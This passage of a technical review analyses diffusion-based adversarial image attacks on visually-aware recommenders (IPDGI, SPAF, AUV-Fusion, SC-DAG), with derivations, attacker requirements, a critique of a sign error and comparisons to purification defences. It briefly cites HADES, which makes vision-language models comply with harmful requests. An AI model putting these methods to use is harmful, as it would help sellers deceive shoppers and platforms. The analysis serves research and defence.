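$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(\epsilon + \eta)$$

Without $\eta$, this is the standard forward process. A diffusion model trained on ordinary images then denoises $x_t$ step by step, and the seller uploads the final picture.

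Chen and colleagues say that $\eta$ fuses naturally with the Gaussian noise because it also starts out as a Gaussian sample. This is true only before the optimisation, which turns $\eta$ into a pattern that depends on the photo and the extractor. It has to depend on them because random noise wouldn't move the features towards the reference.

### What the attacker needs

According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker knows only the recommender's feature extractor. In their experiments this is ResNet152, a publicly available pre-trained image classifier that turns a photo into 2,048 features. But the clustering step also uses the photos of the other items in the catalogue and a count of how often people interacted with each, so an attacker who knew only the extractor couldn't carry out the attack as described. This extra requirement is modest, because a seller could collect the photos from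 the site and estimate popularity from reviews or best-seller lists.

All three recommenders in the study use the same ResNet152, even DVBPR, which Kang and colleagues designed to train its own extractor. Downloading the network is enough for an attacker only if the platform uses it unmodified.

The generator is also free to download. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained it on ImageNet photos at 256 by 256 pixels. It is unconditional, meaning it takes no label or text, so a user can't specify a shampoo bottle. All its information about the product comes from the noisy photo and the guidance described below. It works directly on pixels, without the compression used in latent diffusion, so no encoder or decoder can blur the perturbation. Resizing might still blur it, because ResNet extractors usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

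### Guidance: from a class label to the original photo

Denoising involves chance, and the model could change the product's shape or label. IPDGI therefore adds guidance, an extra term that steers each denoising step. The method comes from Dhariwal and Nichol, who used it to make an unconditional model draw a particular class, such as corgis. They trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to push the picture a little towards "corgi" at every step.

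To see how this works, start with an ordinary step. Given the noisy picture $x_t$, the model proposes a Gaussian distribution for the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. To draw class $y$, one multiplies this distribution by the classifier's probability for $y$:

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y) \;\propto\; p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p_\phi(y \mid x_{t-1})$$

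In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Writing $x$ for $x_{t-1}$,

$$\log p(x \mid x_t, y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \log p_\phi(y \mid x) + \text{const}$$

The first term is a simple quadratic, but the second involves a whole neural network, and nobody can sample from that exactly. Each step is small, however, so $x$ will land close to $\mu$. In that small region a straight line is a good approximation:

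$$\log p_\phi(y \mid x) \approx \log p_\phi(y \mid \mu) + (x-\mu)^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

Substituting this and completing the square gives

$$\log p(x \mid x_t, y) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const}$$

This is still a Gaussian with variance $\Sigma$, but its mean has moved from $\mu$ to $\mu + \Sigma g$. Guiding a step therefore only requires computing the gradient of a log-probability, multiplying it by the step's variance, and adding the result to the mean. For the same gradient, a noisier step (larger $\Sigma$) shifts the mean further.

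Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the push by a guidance scale $s$, so the mean becomes $\mu + s\Sigma g$. This has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$. They needed a scale above 1. At $s = 1$ the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but people couldn't see that class in them. At $s = 10$ they could. A dishonest seller wants a picture like the ones made at $s = 1$, which changes a network's output without changing what people see. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes classifier guidance as something like a gradient attack on the classifier.

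IPDGI could have used guidance in that way, by steering each step towards the features of the reference item. It uses guidance for the opposite purpose, to keep the picture close to the original photo, and leaves the attack entirely to the perturbation in the noise. In place of the classifier's probability it needs one that is high when the current picture resembles $x_0$:

$$p(x_0 \mid x_t) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-s\,D(x_0, x_t)\right)$$

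Here $D$ is a distance between the two pictures. Chen and colleagues call theirs the mean squared error, although their formula shows a plain norm. The gradient of the log-probability is $-s\nabla_{x_t} D$, so the guided mean is

$$\mu - s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_0, x_t)$$

This version needs no classifier, which saves the seller from training one on noisy images.

### A wrong sign

Chen and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign instead of a minus in both the exponential and the guided mean. With a positive scale, their version pushes the picture away from the original.

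Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.30, and both its current value and the model's mean are 0.20. The variance is 0.01, the scale is 15 and $D$ is the squared difference, so the gradient is 2 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.20. With the minus sign, the mean moves closer to the original, to 0.20 − 15 × 0.01 × (−0.20) = 0.23, whereas the plus sign moves it farther away, to 0.17. The printed exponential also can't be a probability, because it grows without limit as the pictures become less alike.

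The sign is probably a writing error, since the same paper says that a larger scale makes the result more similar to the original, which is true only with a minus sign. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had already presented nearly the same guidance, with the correct sign, as part of a defence against adversarial images.

### How much of the perturbation enters the photo?

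In the noising formula, the factor $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ multiplies both the Gaussian noise and the perturbation. If noising stops early, this factor is small, so the perturbation is scaled down too. IPDGI uses 15 diffusion steps by default.

Calculating the factor requires assuming a noise schedule. The calculation here uses the standard linear schedule with 1,000 steps from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), and assumes that IPDGI stops at step 15. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their 256-pixel ImageNet models with 1,000 steps on a linear schedule, so the assumed schedule suits the generator.

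By step 15 the noise parameter $\beta$ has reached only 0.00038. Multiplying the fifteen factors $(1-\beta_s)$ gives $\bar{\alpha}_{15} = 0.9964$, and so

$$\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{15}} = 0.998, \qquad \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{15}} = \sqrt{0.0036} = 0.060$$

The photo keeps 99.8% of its strength and the perturbation keeps 6%, so a change of 16 brightness levels shrinks to 16 × 0.060 = 0.96, or about one level out of 255.

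The Gaussian noise shrinks by the same factor but starts much stronger. These models usually store brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where a standard deviation of 1 equals 127.5 levels. At step 15 the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 7.6 levels. The table gives the same quantities for other stopping points.

| Noising stops at step | Weight of photo | Weight of noise | Perturbation, at most (levels) | Gaussian noise, standard deviation (levels) |
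|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.998 | 0.060 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 0.980 | 0.201 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| 250 | 0.724 | 0.690 | 11.0 | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 16.0 | 127.5 |

The row for step 60 covers another plausible reading. Diffusion models often take only every fourth step, 250 in all, to run faster, as Dhariwal and Nichol did for their ImageNet pictures. Fifteen of these longer steps reach roughly step 60 of the full schedule, where the perturbation is about three levels.

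The 15 steps most likely stop partway between the clean photo and pure noise, though this is still an assumption. The algorithm in Chen and colleagues' paper does describe the noised photo as complete Gaussian noise, which suggests that the steps cover the whole schedule. But they also found that more steps made the picture drift further from the original, which fits a process that stops early and gets closer to pure noise as steps are added. One of their charts also labels the setting "purify steps". In addition, the usual way of shrinking the linear schedule doesn't work for 15 steps. In the version given by *Schedule Your Edit* (2024), the last $\beta$ for a schedule of $T$ steps is about $20/T$. For 15 steps that is 1.33, and a $\beta$ above 1 would require the square root of a negative number.

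The largest perturbation limit the authors tried, 256, also fits this reading. It is more than the full brightness range, so a perturbation that large could have covered the product completely if added directly to a photo. But multiplied by 0.06, the limit comes to about 15 brightness levels.

### Does denoising keep the signal?

Even this one level has to survive the denoising. The network has learned to predict all of the noise in a picture, and nothing in its training teaches it to separate $\eta$ from $\epsilon$. If $\hat{\epsilon}$ is its prediction, the estimate of the clean photo works out as

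$$\hat{x}_0 = x_0 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\left(\epsilon + \eta - \hat{\epsilon}\right)$$

If the network predicts perfectly, $\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon + \eta$, so the bracket is zero and the seller gets back the original photo. The attacker does best when the network predicts all the Gaussian noise and none of the perturbation, but even then only a faint $0.06\,\eta$ remains, the same single level as before. The real attack takes many small steps instead of one jump, but the network has the same task at each step, so the attack still depends on the denoiser mistakenly leaving the perturbation out of its prediction.

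Guidance with the correct sign makes things slightly worse for the attacker, because pulling the picture towards the clean original also weakens the perturbation. Over 15 steps at scale 15, with the schedule above and $D$ as the sum of squared differences, it closes at most about a tenth of the gap between the picture and the original. If $D$ is the mean over all 196,608 colour values, as the name "mean squared error" suggests, guidance has practically no effect with either sign, and the picture stays close to the original mainly because the process adds so little noise.

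IPDGI relies on a diffusion model to preserve its adversarial signal, but published defences use almost the same procedure to remove such signals. In this defence, called purification, the platform adds noise to an incoming photo and denoises it before computing its features. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as more noise is added. Wang and colleagues tested purification on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photos, with perturbations of up to 8 levels. Four rounds of 36 steps raised a classifier's accuracy on attacked photos from 0% to 90%.

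One of the important differences between the two cases is that fifteen steps is a light treatment, which favours the attacker. Nie and colleagues go 30% of the way through the schedule, equivalent to 300 steps, in their example of face photos with perturbations of 16 levels. Wang and colleagues warn that short noising can leave some of the perturbation in the picture. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) similarly notes that a noised copy of the attacked image, used as a starting point, still carries some of its corrupted structure. So it is quite possible that a 15-step denoiser would miss part of an adversarial pattern.

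The other difference weakens the attack. A purifier receives a photo that already contains the perturbation, so the formula multiplies the perturbation by the photo's weight, 0.998, and keeps nearly all 16 levels. IPDGI adds the perturbation with the noise, which has a weight of 0.060. If the attack had added $\eta$ to the photo first and noised the result for 15 steps, the denoiser would have started with a signal almost 17 times as strong, but more of the visible distortion would presumably have survived too. A simpler explanation for the clean look of IPDGI's pictures is that the attack shrinks the perturbation to about one level before denoising begins.

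The defences also guide the model towards a different image than IPDGI does. Wang and colleagues have no clean original, so they guide towards the attacked photo and keep the guidance scale low to avoid restoring the perturbation. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) argues that some of the perturbation returns anyway. The seller in IPDGI has the clean original and guides towards that, so in principle IPDGI's guidance removes perturbations better than the defence's does.

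One level can still matter to a neural network, because the network adds up small effects from the whole picture. If the perturbation shifts each of the 196,608 colour values by 0.96 levels in a known pattern of ups and downs, under random noise of 7.6 levels, the picture's match with that pattern is about 56 times larger than chance would produce. No single pixel reveals this signal. It may still be too weak to move the features far enough. If features moved in proportion to the perturbation, they would move only 6% as far as they did in the optimisation. For Ana in the earlier example, the first feature would rise from 0.20 to 0.236 instead of 0.80, and the item's score from 0.31 to 0.34, which leaves it in last place. Real extractors aren't that regular, but Liu and Larson also found that a small perturbation could be too weak. EXPA with a limit of 4 levels did nothing for items under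 VBPR on Amazon Men, though it had a more distant reference item to imitate.

The main evidence that the signal survives denoising comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues ran the guided diffusion without any perturbation. Items got less exposure than with the full attack on all three recommenders, so the perturbation seems to contribute something. A more direct test would compare the features of the photo with those of the reference item, before and after denoising, but Chen and colleagues measured only exposure, recommendation accuracy and image quality.

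The attack doesn't make this comparison either. It optimises the perturbation for the picture $x_0 + \eta$, which nobody uploads, and never adjusts it for the changes the diffusion model makes. An attacker with more computing power could optimise through the denoising steps, so that the finished photo itself matches the reference. Nie and colleagues worked out how to compute gradients through these steps without running out of memory, to test their defence against attackers who know about it.

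## What changes when the attack works on styles or latent codes instead of pixels?

IPDGI optimises its perturbation in pixels before applying the diffusion model. Three later attacks change a more compact description of the photo, from which an image generator produces the pixels. SPAF changes the photo's style, roughly its colours and textures. AUV-Fusion and SC-DAG change the latent code of a diffusion model. A generator trained on real photos tends to render such changes as a different shade or weave rather than as speckle.

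In return, the attacker gives up a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. With a pixel bound of 8 levels, no colour value can move by more than 8, but a bound on a latent code sets no such limit. *SCA* (2024), a study of attacks that use latent codes, argues that even small changes to a code can alter an image significantly, and that this is hard to control with norm bounds. Each of the three designs therefore needs some other way to keep the product the same.

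### SPAF: borrowing the style of popular items

*Attacking Visually-aware Recommender Systems with Transferable and Imperceptible Adversarial Styles* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented SPAF. Ling and colleagues, who used SPAF as a baseline for AUV-Fusion, describe it as transferring the visual style of popular items to target items. They list its components and training settings but not its formulas. One component is a decoder trained separately for each dataset, which is consistent with adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a standard style-transfer method that defines "style" precisely.

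A convolutional network turns a photo into a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a rough brown surface, appears at each place in the photo. AdaIN treats the arrangement of high and low values within a channel as content, and the channel's average and spread as style. With $F_{c,p}$ for the value of channel $c$ at place $p$, and $n$ places in all, the style consists of

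$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p F_{c,p}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \left(F_{c,p}-\mu_c\right)^2}$$

A layer that style transfer often uses has 512 channels, so the style of a whole photo comes to 1,024 numbers. To give the target photo $x$ the style of a popular item's photo $s$, AdaIN rescales each channel:

$$F'_{c,p} = \sigma_c(s)\,\frac{F_{c,p}(x)-\mu_c(x)}{\sigma_c(x)} + \mu_c(s)$$

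Suppose a channel of the target photo has the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four places, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. If the same channel in the popular photo has mean 8 and standard deviation 1, matching them changes the values to 7, 7, 9 and 9. The first two values are still lower than the last two, so the outline of the shoe remains, but the pattern is stronger everywhere and varies less.

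The decoder turns the rescaled channels into a picture. Ling and colleagues report training it for 300,000 epochs with 8 photos at a time, which took about 18 hours per dataset on one graphics card. An epoch normally means a pass through the whole dataset, and 300,000 passes through the 110,636 photos of Amazon Men would need about 64,000 updates a second to finish in that time. They must mean 300,000 updates, which is about 22 passes.

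SPAF takes its styles from popular items, but popularity alone can be misleading, as it was for Liu and Larson's best-selling grey coat. SPAF also has a component called StyleBPR, which produces vectors of length 100 and has the training settings of an ordinary recommender. The name suggests that it applies BPR to style features to learn which styles customers choose. If so, it would help the attacker avoid items that sell well for reasons other than their looks.

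Style is likely to affect rank because each feature from a ResNet extractor is the mean of one channel of the last convolutional layer, taken over all positions in the photo. This is the same kind of quantity as $\mu_c$. Style transfer changes the means in an earlier layer, usually of a different network, so it doesn't reproduce the popular item's features exactly. Still, an extractor that averages over positions should respond strongly to a change of material or colour.

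Ling and colleagues also say that SPAF works across systems, which requires the altered photo to affect an extractor the attacker never used and the new shop's customers to like the borrowed style. For the extractor, the argument is that pixel noise exploits one network's particular weights, while making a shoe browner changes the features produced by almost any network trained on photos. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* gives this argument some support from image classification. It changes styles such as vivid colours and sharp outlines, along with others that have no clear interpretation, and reports more natural-looking images than earlier attacks without a pixel bound. It also finds that defences designed for pixel changes do little against these style changes.

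*StyLess*, by contrast, finds that attacks on classifiers transfer less well because they don't separate style features from content features. It therefore computes the noise on several networks with deliberately altered style features, so that the noise can't depend on how one network encodes style. The two findings are compatible if the size of the change matters. Faint noise can shift one network's style features without changing the style that a person sees, and another network may not react to it. A real change of colour should transfer, but shoppers can see it. For SPAF, this means that the more an attack relies on style that every network picks up, the harder it is to call the photo unchanged. Colour and texture are also much of what customers pay for when they buy clothes.

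### AUV-Fusion: from purchase histories to a latent code

SPAF, EXPA and IPDGI all imitate popular products. AUV-Fusion instead summarises customers' purchases in a vector and trains a small network to turn that vector into a change to the photo's latent code.

The summary comes from a graph that links each user to the items they have interacted with. Every user and every item starts with a random vector. A method called LightGCN then updates the vectors in rounds, replacing each user's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of their items:

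$$e_u^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\; e_i^{(k-1)}$$

$N_u$ is the set of items linked to user $u$, and $N_i$ is the set of users linked to item $i$. Each item gets its new vector from its users by the same rule, and each final vector is the average over all rounds. The square roots keep very active users and very popular items from dominating.

Suppose Ana has bought only a shoe, and Ben has bought the same shoe and a shirt. After one round, Ana's vector contains only the shoe, with weight $1/\sqrt{1 \times 2} = 0.71$. By the third round it also contains the shirt, with weight 0.25, because information has travelled from the shirt to Ben, from Ben to the shoe and from the shoe to Ana. Ana's vector now reflects the tastes of people who buy similar things, which Ling and colleagues call high-order preferences.

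AUV-Fusion builds a second graph from the photos. It compares the image features of all items by cosine similarity, keeps only each item's closest matches, and mixes the features of linked items. Each user then gets a visual vector $e_{u,v}$, a weighted sum of the mixed features of the items they took. The user's full vector is the sum

$$e_u = e_{u,\mathrm{id}} + e_{u,v}$$

where $e_{u,\mathrm{id}}$ is the result of the purchase graph.

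LightGCN normally trains its random starting vectors with BPR. Ling and colleagues call the vectors trainable but give no loss for training them. Without training, two people with similar purchases would still get similar vectors, but the values in those vectors would be unrelated to what the products look like.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, turns $e_u$ into a perturbation. It maps the vector to 256 numbers, passes these through an attention layer and two more ordinary layers, and ends with the tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Reshaping the output gives a block $\delta$ of 4 × 28 × 28 numbers, the size of the photo's latent code.

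All customers see the same photo of an item, so the attack must combine many users into one perturbation. It probably does this in the attention layer, whose query is the mean of its inputs. Taking a mean makes sense if the inputs are the vectors of many users. With only one user, there would be nothing to average and the attention weight would always be 1.

The MLP also receives no information about the target photo, so once trained, it produces the same $\delta$ for a shoe and a shirt if the users are the same. Either the attacker trains a separate MLP for each item, or all ten target items share one $\delta$, which the decoder renders differently for each photo. Ling and colleagues don't say which.

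### Adding the perturbation and rebuilding the photo

An encoder compresses the photo $x_0$ into the latent code $z_0$. AUV-Fusion adds Gaussian noise to the code by the usual formula, and only then adds the perturbation:

$$\tilde{z}_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon + \eta\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is a number that sets the strength, not the perturbation itself as in IPDGI. The order of the two additions matters. IPDGI adds its perturbation to the Gaussian noise before scaling, which on the most plausible reading cuts it to about 6% of its strength. In AUV-Fusion nothing shrinks the perturbation. With $\hat{\epsilon}$ for the noise that the denoising network predicts, the estimate of the clean code is

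$$\hat{z}_0 = z_0 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(\epsilon-\hat{\epsilon}) + \eta\,\delta}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

If the network predicts the Gaussian noise exactly and includes none of the perturbation in its prediction, the code shifts by $\eta\,\delta/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$. When the photo's weight, $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$, has fallen to 0.72, for example, this shift is 1.4 times as large as the added perturbation. If the network predicts the whole perturbation as part of the noise, the code does not shift.

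DDIM then denoises the code step by step. The denoising network can take a text prompt, but the attack leaves it empty so that text doesn't interfere with the perturbation. A decoder turns the denoised code into the altered photo $x_{\text{adv}}$. The denoising is deterministic, but the initial Gaussian noise is random, so an attacker has to reuse the same noise to get the same photo again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, criticise diffusion attacks that perturb only the initial code, because drift can accumulate over the many denoising steps until the picture no longer resembles the model's training images. Their own attack also uses the intermediate states. AUV-Fusion, too, adds its perturbation at a single step, and Ling and colleagues describe that step only as "appropriate".

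### Three losses and one trained network

To train the MLP, AUV-Fusion generates an altered photo and scores it with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = \left\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}(x_0) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{adv}}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}} = 1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x_0, x_{\text{adv}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\cos\left(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\, e_u\right)$$

CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions, so photos of the same kind of thing get similar vectors. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ should keep a running shoe recognisable as one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}}$ uses the structural similarity index to preserve edges and local contrast. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, $f$ is a ready-made image network such as ResNet, and the loss falls as the angle between the photo's feature vector and the user vector shrinks. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}$,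 a weighted sum of the three losses.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}}$ are lowest when the photo is unchanged, so only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ trains the MLP to alter it. The three loss weights determine how much the photo changes. Ling and colleagues don't report these weights or the strength $\eta$, which makes the attack hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

Gradient descent adjusts only the weights $W$ of the MLP, over 100 epochs. The chain of derivatives is

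$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{\partial x_{\text{adv}}}\;\frac{\partial x_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \delta}\;\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial W}$$

The middle factor passes through the decoder and the denoising steps. Those networks stay frozen, as do the encoder, CLIP and $f$, but the gradient still depends on how their outputs change with their inputs. (One sentence in the paper describes the parameters "unrelated to the diffusion process" as frozen. Read literally, this would allow the diffusion model to change, but the rest of the description contradicts that.) The user vector must also stay fixed, at least in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$. Otherwise training could lower the loss by turning Ana's vector towards the photo, without changing the photo.

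A pattern that the denoiser removes does not lower the loss, so training moves the MLP towards patterns that survive. This feedback is the main technical advance over IPDGI, which lacks it.

### Do photos and users share a space?

The cosine in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ requires the photo's feature vector and the user vector to have the same number of dimensions, and it is useful only if each dimension represents the same thing in both. Ling and colleagues write that the loss projects image features into the space of user vectors, but their formula contains no projection, and they use $f$ without further training.

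One explanation lies in the visual half of the user vector. $e_{u,v}$ is a sum of image features from the user's past purchases. If those features also come from $f$, then $e_{u,v}$ is already in the same space as $f(x_{\text{adv}})$. The top of the cosine splits into two parts:

$$f(x_{\text{adv}})^{\top} e_u = f(x_{\text{adv}})^{\top} e_{u,\mathrm{id}} + f(x_{\text{adv}})^{\top} e_{u,v}$$

The part with $e_{u,v}$ is higher when the photo resembles what the user has bought. The part with $e_{u,\mathrm{id}}$ comes from random starting vectors and has no evident relation to image features. On this reading, AUV-Fusion works like EXPA with many reference items instead of one. It is even more like the AlexRank version of INSA, which moves a photo's features towards all users' past purchases.

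Alternatively, the attack may contain a projection that the formula omits. That projection would have to be trained, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ alone wouldn't be enough, because the easiest solution would be to map every photo onto the user vector. VBPR solves the same problem by training its matrix $E$ on purchases to match products' looks with users' tastes. AUV-Fusion would need a similar step before the attack begins.

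Neither explanation makes $e_u$ the same as the platform's user vector. A recommender's vectors have no fixed axes, because rotating all the user and item vectors together changes no score. Take Ana's taste vector (0.8, 0.3) and item A's features (0.9, 0.4) from the first example, which give a score of 0.84. A quarter turn makes them (−0.3, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.9), and the score is still 0.84. But if the attacker's model learned the turned vector for Ana and the platform learned the original vector for the item, their product is only 0.05. Agreement with the attacker's $e_u$ therefore helps on the platform only if it moves the photo towards a look that customers there buy. The visual half can do this, but it's hard to see how the purchase half could unless training has first tied it to the photos.

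### How much does the attacker know?

Ling and colleagues' test was strictly black-box only if the attacker's stand-in extractor $f$ differed from the platform's extractor $\Phi$. They give ResNet as an example of both. If the VBPR experiments used the same public network for both, the attacker would have had the exact gradients of an extractor it was not supposed to know. DVBPR is the cleaner test because it trains its own extractor.

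The attacker also has the purchase histories of a tenth of the users. If those users are about as active as average, that is about 25,000 interactions on Amazon Men and 65,000 on Tradesy. The usual definition of black-box doesn't cover such customer data.

How unrealistic this is depends on the shop. The Amazon data come from product reviews, which anyone can read, so a patient seller could collect the histories of people who write reviews. If a site keeps purchases private, the seller would need a leak or a dishonest insider. The version trained on another site's data avoids this problem because the seller could use a public research dataset and would need only the photo of the item to promote from the target platform. However, this version assumes that customers of the two sites like similar looks.

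### SC-DAG: changing the product and leaving the background alone

In *SC-DAG* (Semantic-Constrained Diffusion Adversarial Generation), Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) return to imitating a reference item, but they choose more carefully which item to imitate and which part of the photo to change. They identify three weaknesses of earlier attacks: uncontrolled changes to pixels, an "energy dispersion dilemma", and reference items that don't match the target in meaning.

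"Energy dispersion" presumably means spreading the change over the whole photo, including parts that contribute little. SC-DAG finds the product's outline by segmentation, which labels each part of a picture as belonging to an object or not, and concentrates the perturbation on meaningful regions. If the product fills 40% of the photo and the attacker has a fixed limit on the sum of squared changes, leaving out the background allows each remaining value to change by $\sqrt{1/0.4} = 1.58$ times as much. If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately, as in EXPA, leaving out the background doesn't allow larger changes to the product.

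A clean background is useful because product photos often have a plain white one, where Cohen and colleagues found that noise became visible first. But the changes now fall on the product, which the photo is supposed to show accurately. An altered weave in a jacket is harder to notice than specks on white, and more misleading for someone who wants to know what the jacket is made of.

An attacker also can't confine a change as exactly in latent space as in pixels. One cell of the latent code usually covers 8 × 8 pixels, so a sandal strap 5 pixels wide is narrower than a cell. The decoder also uses neighbouring cells to draw each pixel, so some of the change spreads across the outline. The attacker can fix this by pasting the original background back in afterwards, though this may leave a visible seam.

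For the reference item, SC-DAG uses what Lin and colleagues call a hybrid strategy, which balances popularity against semantic similarity. A simple way to do that would be a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(j) = w\,\text{popularity}(j) + (1-w)\,\text{similarity}(i,j)$$

where $i$ is the target item and $j$ a candidate. Suppose the target is a new trainer and $w$ is one half. The site's best-selling jeans have popularity 1.0 but similarity 0.2, for a score of 0.60. A trainer that sells fairly well has 0.6 and 0.8, for 0.70. A near-identical trainer that hardly sells has 0.1 and 0.95, for about 0.53. The attack would imitate the trainer that sells fairly well. Liu and Larson's attacker would have taken the jeans. IPDGI also looks for a popular item of a similar kind, but only within the target's own k-means group, even if a much better seller lies just across the border.

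SC-DAG's generator is a conditional latent diffusion model, which takes an input besides the noisy latent code to guide the image it generates. In principle, SC-DAG can use this input to preserve the product's appearance, an option that IPDGI's unconditional model doesn't have.

Lin and colleagues report that their attack promotes target items in several visually-aware recommenders more successfully than earlier attacks, while the altered pictures remain hard to tell from the originals and overall recommendations change little. Their abstract gives no figures for these results. In it, they credit the segmentation, the diffusion model and the better reference item together, so the abstract doesn't show which matters most. They have released their code, which should allow others to test each component separately.

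### The four designs compared

| Attack | What it imitates | Where the signal enters | What the attacker must know | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPDGI | The most popular item in the target's k-means group | In the Gaussian noise added to the pixels | The extractor, the catalogue photos and item popularity | Unconditional pixel diffusion model, trained on ImageNet |
| SPAF | The style of popular items | In the style features, before decoding | Popular items and their photos, and probably purchase data for StyleBPR | Style-transfer decoder, trained for each dataset |
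| AUV-Fusion | The tastes of observed users | In the latent code, after noising | Histories of 10% of users and photos of their items, or the same kind of data from another site | Pretrained latent diffusion model with an empty prompt |
| SC-DAG | An item that is both popular and similar in meaning | In latent space, concentrated on meaningful regions of the photo | Item popularity and catalogue photos; the abstract doesn't specify access to the extractor | Conditional latent diffusion model |

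## Which conditioning and guidance choices decide the result?

IPDGI and AUV-Fusion both let the attacker choose where to put the perturbation, how much noise to add to the photo, how strongly to guide the denoising, and whether to give the model a prompt. Each study varies a few of these settings but tests only one place to put the perturbation. Most of the other evidence comes from diffusion attacks on image classifiers and on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Those studies are good evidence of how a generator changes a picture but weaker evidence of how the change affects rank, since Anelli and colleagues found that a wrong label often does not improve an item's rank.

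### Where the signal enters

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers, separates attacks that steer the sampler (the procedure that denoises step by step) from attacks that use the diffusion model only to render pictures. It classifies only two of its ten papers on vision-language models as steering the sampler.

The simplest way to steer is to perturb one point and let the denoising run. ACA, an attack on classifiers, runs DDIM backwards (DDIM inversion) to find the noise from which the model would regenerate a given photo, then perturbs that noise. IPDGI also adds its signal to the starting noise, but draws that noise at random. AUV-Fusion adds its signal to one noisy latent code.

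In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang and colleagues measured what happens after such a push. They compared the noise that the network predicts for the clean photo with the noise it predicts for the perturbed one. The two predictions drifted apart as denoising went on, and the gap was largest at the last step. Their own attack, HAM, therefore perturbs the latent code at every step, in a loop:

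1. HAM simulates the remaining denoising steps and computes how a change to the current code would affect the classifier's loss on the finished picture.
2. It removes the part of this gradient that points along the predicted noise, because changes in that direction would corrupt the denoising. It then changes the code slightly, and by less at lower noise levels.
3. It resets the mean and spread of each channel to those of the clean photo's code at the same noise level.
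4. It takes one ordinary denoising step.

The reset in the third operation uses the AdaIN formula, with the clean photo as the style source. It keeps the picture close to the original, but would partly weaken an attack that works by changing overall colour or texture.

When Wang and colleagues computed their multi-step attack, HAM, on one classifier, ResNet-50, it fooled nine others 66.6% of the time on average. The figure for DiffAttack, an earlier single-point attack, was 60.4%. But more entry points don't help by themselves. With ordinary prompt guidance and no corrections, HAM had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 69.7, compared with 62.9 for DiffAttack. FID measures how far a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set, and lower is better. The corrections reduced HAM's FID to 61.9. IPDGI, SPAF and AUV-Fusion each add their signal once, so it remains untested whether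 adding it repeatedly, with corrections, would also raise an item's rank.

The signal can also enter through the text. A diffusion model receives a prompt as a set of vectors called the text embedding, which an attacker can alter. Alotaibi and Ahmed list an attack on object detectors that perturbs the latent code and the embedding of the empty prompt together at the last step, producing patches that look like brand logos.

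Finally, an attacker can leave the sampler unchanged and add pixel noise to the finished picture. HADES, which makes VLMs comply with harmful requests, adds its noise after Stable Diffusion has rendered a scene. A seller who did the same would in effect be running EXPA on a re-rendered photo, and the noise would be as visible as EXPA's.

| Entry point | Attack on a classifier, detector or VLM | Attack on a recommender |
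|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start | ACA | IPDGI |
| One noisy latent code | DiffAttack | AUV-Fusion |
| Every denoising step | HAM | – |
| Text embedding | Logo-style patches | – |
| Pixel layer added afterwards | HADES | – |

### The cost of gradients, and searching without them

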